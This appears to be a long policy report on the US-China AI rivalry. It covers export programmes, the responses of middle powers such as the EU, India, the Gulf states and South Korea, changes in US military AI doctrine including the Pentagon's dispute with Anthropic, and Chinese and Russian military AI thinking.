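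The three agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers. For example, a hospital wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being told. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. A developer can fully prevent distillation only by keeping its best model to itself, which means earning nothing from selling access to it.

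### Selling the American stack

The main American answer to cheap Chinese AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to propose packages covering the whole AI stack (*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*). American officials then present the approved packages to foreign buyers as a standing "menu", the Commerce Department's term. Companies can also form a group for a particular deal, and then need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

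An approved package may receive help from American diplomats, access to federal finance and faster review of export licences, according to the International Trade Administration. Only the finance resembles a conventional subsidy. Faster licensing removes an obstacle the government created when it began to control chip exports.

By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials warned at the time that they lacked the staff for the work. In November the department selected the first 33 packages and said it would start accepting applications for specific deals on November 30, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* from the Chinese news service Cailian (财联社, 2026). The administration also planned to name about a dozen AI companies, including Nvidia, as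 "national champions" and help them expand overseas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*.

So far, the programme has mainly produced a list of things for sale. The government has announced large deals, such as a late November agreement to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). But the United States had already agreed to large chip sales in the Gulf in May 2025, before the programme existed, so such a deal is poor evidence of what the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. One test of what it adds is whether the approved companies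 win contracts in countries where they had none before, or where a Chinese company had made a lower offer.

The programme is also a partial answer to low prices. Cheap finance helps a government that wants to build a data centre, but it does little for a start-up in Nairobi choosing between a free Chinese model and an American one priced per token. Buyers can also run Chinese models on the American chips. A good American open-weight model would compete more directly, but Amazon's Ergo still trails the best Chinese one.

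### The buyer's side

A foreign subsidy is partly a gift to a country that imports AI. A company that processes 10 billion tokens a month pays $40,000 at $4.00 per million and $7,000 at $0.70. On the earlier figures, Chinese taxpayers cover $3,000 of the $33,000 it saves. The company can spend the savings on staff or lower its own prices, and a school or clinic that could not afford the American model can now use AI. Domestic developers who sell a competing model lose, but most countries have few of them and many more potential users.

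The traditional objection to cheap subsidised imports is that the seller may drive its competitors out of business and then raise prices. That strategy is difficult with open weights. If Alibaba tripled the price of its own service, other companies could keep offering the Qwen models it had already released, if the licence allowed it. The objection is stronger for chips and cloud services, which a buyer cannot copy, and for future models, which Chinese developers may decide to keep closed once they have enough customers.

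## How do countries outside the two leading powers respond?

Cheap imported AI benefits most countries but leaves them dependent on suppliers that a foreign government can control. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of the AI stack, however much it spends. TSMC makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Other governments therefore have to choose whom to depend on and for what.

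### Align, hedge, build or pool

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) compares strategies for middle powers, states with money and skills but far less AI than the two leaders. The simplest is to align with one supplier, for example by committing to American technology in return for investment and better access. A country that does this avoids most development costs, but it may lose access to Chinese technology and have to accept American rules it dislikes. It also depends almost wholly on one government's goodwill.

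A country that hedges buys from several suppliers so that it can switch if one cuts it off, though this offers little protection if they all answer to the same government. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for compute, but also invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging requires skilled engineers and strict purchasing rules, because a ministry that builds its software around one company's data formats cannot easily switch to another. Chatham House warns that hedging can also make every supplier suspicious, particularly in defence.

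Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run and control without depending on a foreign power. Most countries that want it build only some layers, such as a national data centre or a model in the local language, and import the rest. Products sold as "sovereign" may not reduce this dependence much. Stanford researchers found that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give a country control over where its data sits and which law applies, but not over the underlying technology (Chang, 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*).

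A country can also specialise in a technology that others need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. Specialising takes large investments, and nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. A country can lose what it has built, as Britain did when Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

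Finally, countries can pool their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice. In an interview with Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. The group would probably still buy chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

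### The European Union: pooling

The EU is the most developed example of pooling. Its main strategy document, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), calls the EU "excessively dependent on the US and East Asia" for chips and says three American companies hold over 70% of its cloud market. It mentions China in a footnote about Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The Dutch government's intervention in the company started a dispute that disrupted chip supplies.

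The strategy came with two proposed laws. One, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would make public bodies assess how much foreign control they can accept in a cloud service, using four levels of assurance. It also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the details.

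The Commission's estimates of what Europe needs to spend far exceed the money available. It estimates €120 billion for chips, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors, and another €100 billion for its cloud and AI programmes. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, which will use American chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan relies on €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, but that only about €1 billion is committed.

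The Commission says each gigafactory must have computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, though Stan gives 100,000. With 75,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a site would have a little under a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2 today. Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Brookings article, reports that the first sites will not run until mid-2028.

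Europe's current facilities are smaller. Nineteen "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, are gradually coming into operation. The EU's JUPITER ranked among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### India: some sovereign layers and a hedge

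India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The announcement promised "tech sovereignty" but named neither the United States nor China. A 2018 strategy from NITI Aayog, a government think tank, discussed both countries among others whose AI policies India could learn from. It proposed making India an "AI garage" that would develop products for other developing countries.

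By late 2025 the mission was offering start-ups and researchers about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, in privately run data centres. In February 2026 Sarvam, a start-up the mission supports, presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. The model is about a tenth the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

India has succeeded with sovereign technology before. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) notes that India and Brazil built national digital identity and payment systems for a fraction of what richer countries spent. But those systems are mostly software, and India still imports its AI chips. It also relies on foreign investment: in October 2025, Google alone promised $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, twelve times the mission's budget.

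India also keeps some access to Chinese AI. It has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The Biden administration had just announced caps on India's purchases of American chips, so India had reason to keep an alternative to American suppliers too.

### The Gulf states: alignment with bargaining power

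The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have aligned with the United States and used their capital and energy to negotiate the terms. The UAE's 2017 strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims to place it among the top fifteen countries by 2030.

The agreements with Washington address the rivalry more explicitly. According to the White House, the UAE promised in May 2025 to align its national security rules further with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024.

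Most of the large AI figures announced in the Gulf are plans or pledges. Späth reports that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar committed around $2 trillion to AI-related investments during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE plans a campus in Abu Dhabi with an eventual 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and Saudi Arabia aims for 1.8 gigawatts by 2030 at a cost of $18 billion. The Abu Dhabi site was under construction in November 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That month the US Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, with each allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

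The UAE depends on Washington's approval, although Chatham House describes it as a valued partner rather than a "vassal state". It waited six months after the May agreement for Washington to approve G42, and Washington could refuse the next request. Hosting American data centres also carries a military risk. Iran struck two Amazon sites in the UAE in March 2026.

### South Korea: national models and a chokepoint

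South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's "top three" AI powers, implicitly behind the United States and China. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five Korean teams to develop national models, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) in support. Their target was at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

The ministry takes independence seriously. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest search company, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry would have had little reason to object if it had wanted only the best model for the money.

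South Korea relies on Nvidia for AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of them to the South Korean government and companies. But Nvidia also depends on South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. This memory is a chokepoint in the supply chain because buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.

### Managed dependency

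Späth uses "managed dependency" for a strategy in which a country accepts some dependence but chooses its suppliers, diversifies them where possible and negotiates the terms. The Tony Blair Institute uses "managed dependence" for a similar approach to technologies that a country needs but can do little to influence. It advises countries to make switching easier rather than build a national copy.

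Späth argues that finishing first matters for the United States and China because the loss from coming second grows over time. Other countries compete instead over the terms of their dependence and how well they use AI. They do not need to lead because open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones within months. A country can adapt one of these models for logistics or public services at far lower cost than training its own.

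Governments have more room to negotiate in some layers of the AI stack than in others. A government can play several cloud computing companies against each other, but if only one company makes a machine, it must accept that company's terms or do without. Späth also warns that if American companies learned to prevent distillation, countries that had built their plans on open-weight models could be stranded.

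*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a stronger case for controlling chokepoints. It argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Controlling a chokepoint is useful in almost every combination, but most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States would then have the means and the motive to restrict its best models. A country that supplied something essential could bargain for access.

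Countries that control a chokepoint can themselves depend on other countries, however. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington has been able to press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China by threatening to cut off those parts. If South Korea withheld memory chips, it would lose export income and could lose its supply of Nvidia chips in return.

Others doubt that bargaining over the best models should be the priority. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) rejects Leicht's later proposal to combine Europe's industrial strengths with American models. Caffarra argues that this would deepen American companies' hold on Europe, and disputes the premise that all value will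 depend on the best models.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The US government tested these strategies in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and its more limited public version, Fable. Winter-Levy recounts that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. According to Huxiu, the order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

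Allied countries were not protected, because the order covered allies as well as rivals. Hedging between American companies helped only partly, since OpenAI was also limiting access to GPT-5.6. A company running a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own servers could have carried on. That supports Späth's argument for most ordinary uses, but less so for cybersecurity, where Mythos was especially strong and open-weight models are further behind.

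The argument that chokepoints give countries leverage remains largely untested. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they lost access to the models along with everyone else. None of them is publicly known to have threatened retaliation, and the cut-off lasted less than three weeks. American customers lost access too, which may have added to the pressure to restore it. If AI companies learn to separate foreign users from American ones, a future cut-off could last longer.

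### Rivalry or industrial policy?

The Commission presented the EU's sovereignty package nine days before the June cut-off, as Mondaq points out, so the cut-off cannot have caused it. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* describes the package as an answer to the 2024 Draghi report, which called for the EU to become more competitive and less dependent on foreign suppliers. European companies' share of the EU cloud market had already fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, before the American chip controls could have had much effect.

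Officials' stated reasons also mix security with economics. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), President Ursula von der Leyen cites the need to keep hospitals, power grids and services running. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that fears of dependence, market concentration and political subordination drive the sovereignty debate in many middle powers and emerging economies, and that the American block on Fable reinforced these fears.

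More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated funding for sovereign compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). This funding is better evidence of concern about the United States or China than a strategy alone, though a government may also fund compute to help local start-ups, as India does.

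The US-China rivalry best explains measures that make little commercial sense without it. G42 removed working Huawei equipment, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to one of the company's largest markets. India's cheap compute and Saudi Arabia's effort to rely less on oil income look more like ordinary industrial policy. South Korea's ban on borrowed Chinese components is harder to classify, because the ministry wanted teams to develop their own technology and might have objected to an American component too.

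The US-China rivalry partly shapes European policy even where officials worry more about Washington than Beijing, because US export controls developed to restrain China can also cut off allies. If the US gave the EU a binding guarantee of access to the technology they cover, Europe would still want more data centres to meet growing demand, but it would have much less need for four levels of protection against foreign control.

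## How has competition changed United States military doctrine on AI?

US military AI policy changed during 2026, and officials justify the change by citing a race with America's adversaries. The change is clear from memoranda, contracts and plans for a new headquarters, but much less is public about doctrine itself. It also led to a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon began removing the company's AI from its systems three months before the US government cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models.

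### The rule on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons.

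The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is looser than many people assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment also does not require manual control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to launch a drone, in accordance with the law of war, may have exercised enough judgment even if the drone then picks its own target.

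The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is stricter about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

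Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need the senior review. A weapon's label can therefore exempt it from this review, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that could act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

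Rivalry had little visible effect on the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited changes in technology, the department and the world, along with rules that require the department to reissue directives periodically. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to the trade publication Inside Defense. But officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service.

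The Replicator drone programme was much more clearly linked to China, as Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme could force earlier decisions about which lethal autonomous weapons to use and faced immense technical and staffing problems. Replicator changed what the Pentagon tried to buy, but the rule on human judgment stayed the same.

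### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", in a strategy memorandum from what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He set up seven projects to show the pace he expected:

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies |
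| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Build better AI simulations to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memorandum does not explain |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading models to the department's three million military and civilian staff |
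| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents for administrative work |

Each project had six months to demonstrate something to its intended users. The projects vary widely. Swarm Forge might change how units fight, whereas Enterprise Agents is the kind of project any large company could have.

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying AI. A good competitive argument for the deadline is that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, so a department that took a year to approve a model would be using weaker AI than anyone could download for free.

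But thirty days is little time to learn how a new model behaves on classified networks, and even less adequate for testing a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A weapon built on a model that its developer updated every few months would need almost continuous testing. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy rather than statute, so the board could conceivably waive parts of it, although the memorandum never mentions the directive.

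Hegseth justifies this speed by claiming that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He concludes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but offers no evidence for the comparison. The memorandum's public text does not name China, Russia or any other rival, estimate how good their military AI is, or describe what they would gain if the United States took longer. It attributes the pace of the race to American companies and says the United States is already ahead. The memorandum's classified annex may contain intelligence on rivals.

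It is unclear what Hegseth meant by "alignment". AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals people intend. Officials also use it for getting offices to agree, and the surrounding sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates. He may have been making a familiar complaint about bureaucracy, but if he meant the behaviour of AI, he was telling commanders to accept systems that may not do what they want, including some that would help plan and carry out strikes.

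Even if there is a race, that alone does not justify fielding every system sooner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a comfortable margin can take full precautions, and cuts them only when a competitor is close. Hegseth would therefore need to show that the American lead is small or shrinking. His argument is also much stronger for some projects than for others. An officer can spend some time correcting a chatbot's mistakes in a draft report, but an agent that misidentifies a target may kill civilians or American troops.

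The demand that companies allow "any lawful use" of their models depends less on great-power competition. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put those words into every contract for AI services because he wanted models without company policies that might limit lawful military uses. A defence ministry with no serious rival could want the same thing, since it would rather answer to its own government than to a supplier. The clause matters because American policy permits autonomous weapons, which some AI developers do not want to support.

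### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

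Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in a case about a designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

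On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

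The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In May, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials still had classified work to transfer nine days after the 180-day deadline passed on September 2, and that they expected to finish by October.

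Competition with China is a poor explanation for this dispute, which was over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. A department that cared only about having the best AI would hesitate to exclude a leading developer whose model had already supported operations in Iran. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that a slightly weaker model is more useful in a war than one its maker might restrict. But it could have addressed that worry by moving its own work to another supplier. It also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which made the cost to Anthropic much higher.

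### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended the policy to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial models to their needs, ensure that the systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for their use. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could bring in the newest models from several companies. Trump also ordered plans for secure computing centres, an AI testing range, and common evaluation methods.

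Several provisions address the problem the Pentagon said it had with Anthropic. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement may conflict with the 30-day target for new models, since each major update would now need official approval.

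Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, observes that the memo settles who controls a system once the military is using it, but not whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

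Trump's memorandum replaced one that President Biden issued in 2024. According to the new memorandum, Biden's slowed adoption and created dependence on single suppliers. Horowitz, writing in the same article, nevertheless sees "more continuity than change". Both presidents made human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, and a revision of Directive 3000.09 was already expected. Horowitz worked on these policies in Biden's Pentagon, so he knows them well but may also be inclined to think they have survived. He mainly doubts whether the administration will follow its own rules.

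Others read the memorandum very differently. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the promises on civil liberties as "lip service". These judgments conflict with Horowitz's less than they seem to, because Horowitz compares rules while Small Wars Journal compares priorities. One substantive change is who does the testing. Nguyen notes that under Biden, companies could volunteer their leading models for tests by a civilian standards agency. The national security agencies will now build their own testing system and make assurance a condition of the contract.

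On paper, Trump's memorandum is more cautious than Hegseth's. It requires AI to be "steerable", defined as having internal behaviour that can be shaped so that the system pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which Hegseth may have been willing to leave imperfect five months earlier. Trump also told the Pentagon to make its policies comply with the memorandum, so a weapons programme that cut testing to save time could now be breaking a presidential instruction.

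In his memorandum, Trump cites great-power rivalry as a reason to move quickly. He says competitors have deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but gives no example. Biden's memorandum also had American leadership in its title, so concern about rivals does not explain why the two presidents' priorities differed.

### The missing revision

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was about to pass. No revised text appears to have become public since. The secretary must by law tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know of a revision before the public does.

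The revision's wording will matter more than its date. On June 12, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A revision could also keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but change the policy a great deal in other ways, for instance by exempting more weapons from senior review.

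### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth's largest proposed change to the structure of the armed forces is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced at the Quantico Marine base on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command. Hegseth had already put a single manager in charge of buying unmanned systems in the summer (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

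The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of November 30, obtained by Vincent, setting out the next steps. The command's planners were to issue guidance to the forces and directions to the services on careers in robotics by December 4. They must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by January 7. They aim for a first working version by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

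The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop an attack than the attack costs. If a $20,000 drone forces the other side to fire a $1 million missile, the attacker gains even if the missile destroys the drone. The same reasoning applies against China, Iran or any other opponent with expensive defences. Armies everywhere have also watched cheap drones destroy costly equipment in Ukraine. The United States would probably be buying more drones even without a Chinese rival, but the need to match China's numbers strengthens the case for very large orders.

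In June, before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee made a similar proposal for a robotics and autonomous systems command that would train forces and develop doctrine. The idea therefore had support from both parties well before the Pentagon began to promote it.

### Oversight has not kept up

That same autumn, the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, partly to show commitment to countering adversaries. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new name marks no technical advance and changes no regulations. However, the office's redesigned website now lists only its two most senior officials. Spokespersons would not say who runs the Maven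 Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and intelligence, so it is harder for outsiders to know whom to hold accountable for it.

An October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts in its responsible AI division by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete by April. The January strategy cannot be the only cause of these shortfalls, because the department's responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

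Congress may put some of the safeguards into law. The Senate committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, approved on June 10, would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the bill would also define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

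The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so these rules are not meant as a reason to slow down. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain. Enforcing the rules would also take staff. The Senate would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous weapons, but the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

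### What has changed in training and fighting?

The most direct report of a change in doctrine concerns targeting. In June 2026, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, a Russian article summarising Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents, said that the Pentagon had updated its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to play a larger part in future. This account is second-hand, and an expectation is weaker evidence than an instruction that staff already follow.

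There is better evidence that commanders' daily work is changing. Use of Maven has surged across the forces this year, and the department's leaders have told staff to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. A headquarters that plans with Maven may change how it finds and compares targets long before anyone rewrites the manuals. But wide use does not show how much officers rely on its suggestions or how often they reject them.

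In his January memorandum, Hegseth also told each service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop AI and fighting methods together, and he ordered a review of funding for training exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Commanders therefore have a financial reason to include AI in exercises, whether or not it helps. They could satisfy the reviewers by adding a chatbot to the planning staff without changing how the troops fight.

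The Senate committee has asked the Pentagon to assess whether using AI weakens essential military skills. Exercises in which units lose their AI partway through could help answer that. If officers who normally plan with Maven could no longer plan well without it, AI would have changed how they fight, regardless of official doctrine.

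## How do China and Russia plan to use AI in war?

Officers and scholars connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have written at length about how AI could be used in war. They expect it to change war profoundly, and many hope the change will let China overtake the United States. Russian military writers are more inclined to see AI as a way to improve the weapons and headquarters Russia already has. It is much harder to establish what either country could actually do with AI in battle.

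### The next stage of war

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024. Chinese theorists divide the history of war into stages according to its main tools, starting with swords and other "cold" weapons, followed by guns and then by the tanks and aircraft of mechanised war. They call the current stage "informatized" war, in which networks link sensors to precision weapons. In the next stage, "intelligentized" war, AI would also interpret the data, propose plans and steer many of the machines.

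The stages overlap in practice. China's goal for 2027 is to advance mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Its army may therefore buy armoured vehicles, radio networks and AI software in the same year.

Chinese officers think of an armed force as a system of sensors, command posts, communications and weapons, and of war as a contest between two such systems. The attacker tries to paralyse the enemy's system by hitting the parts that the rest depend on. If ten missile batteries rely on one radar, for example, destroying the radar or feeding it false data may disable all ten. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) notes that the Pentagon believes this theory, called "system destruction warfare", probably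 guides China's whole way of war.

AI could help an army find a crucial radar in a mass of data and direct a strike before the enemy moves it. But it also creates new weak points, because an army that lets a model choose its targets depends on the model's servers and data links, which gives its enemy a strong reason to attack them.

Many Chinese writers see the new stage as a chance of "overtaking on a curve", as a driver who cannot pass on the straight may do at a bend. If AI changed what wins wars, American advantages in older weapons would count for less. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" of this kind. Some Chinese writers think China could challenge American dominance even if only a small part of its forces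 made the change first.

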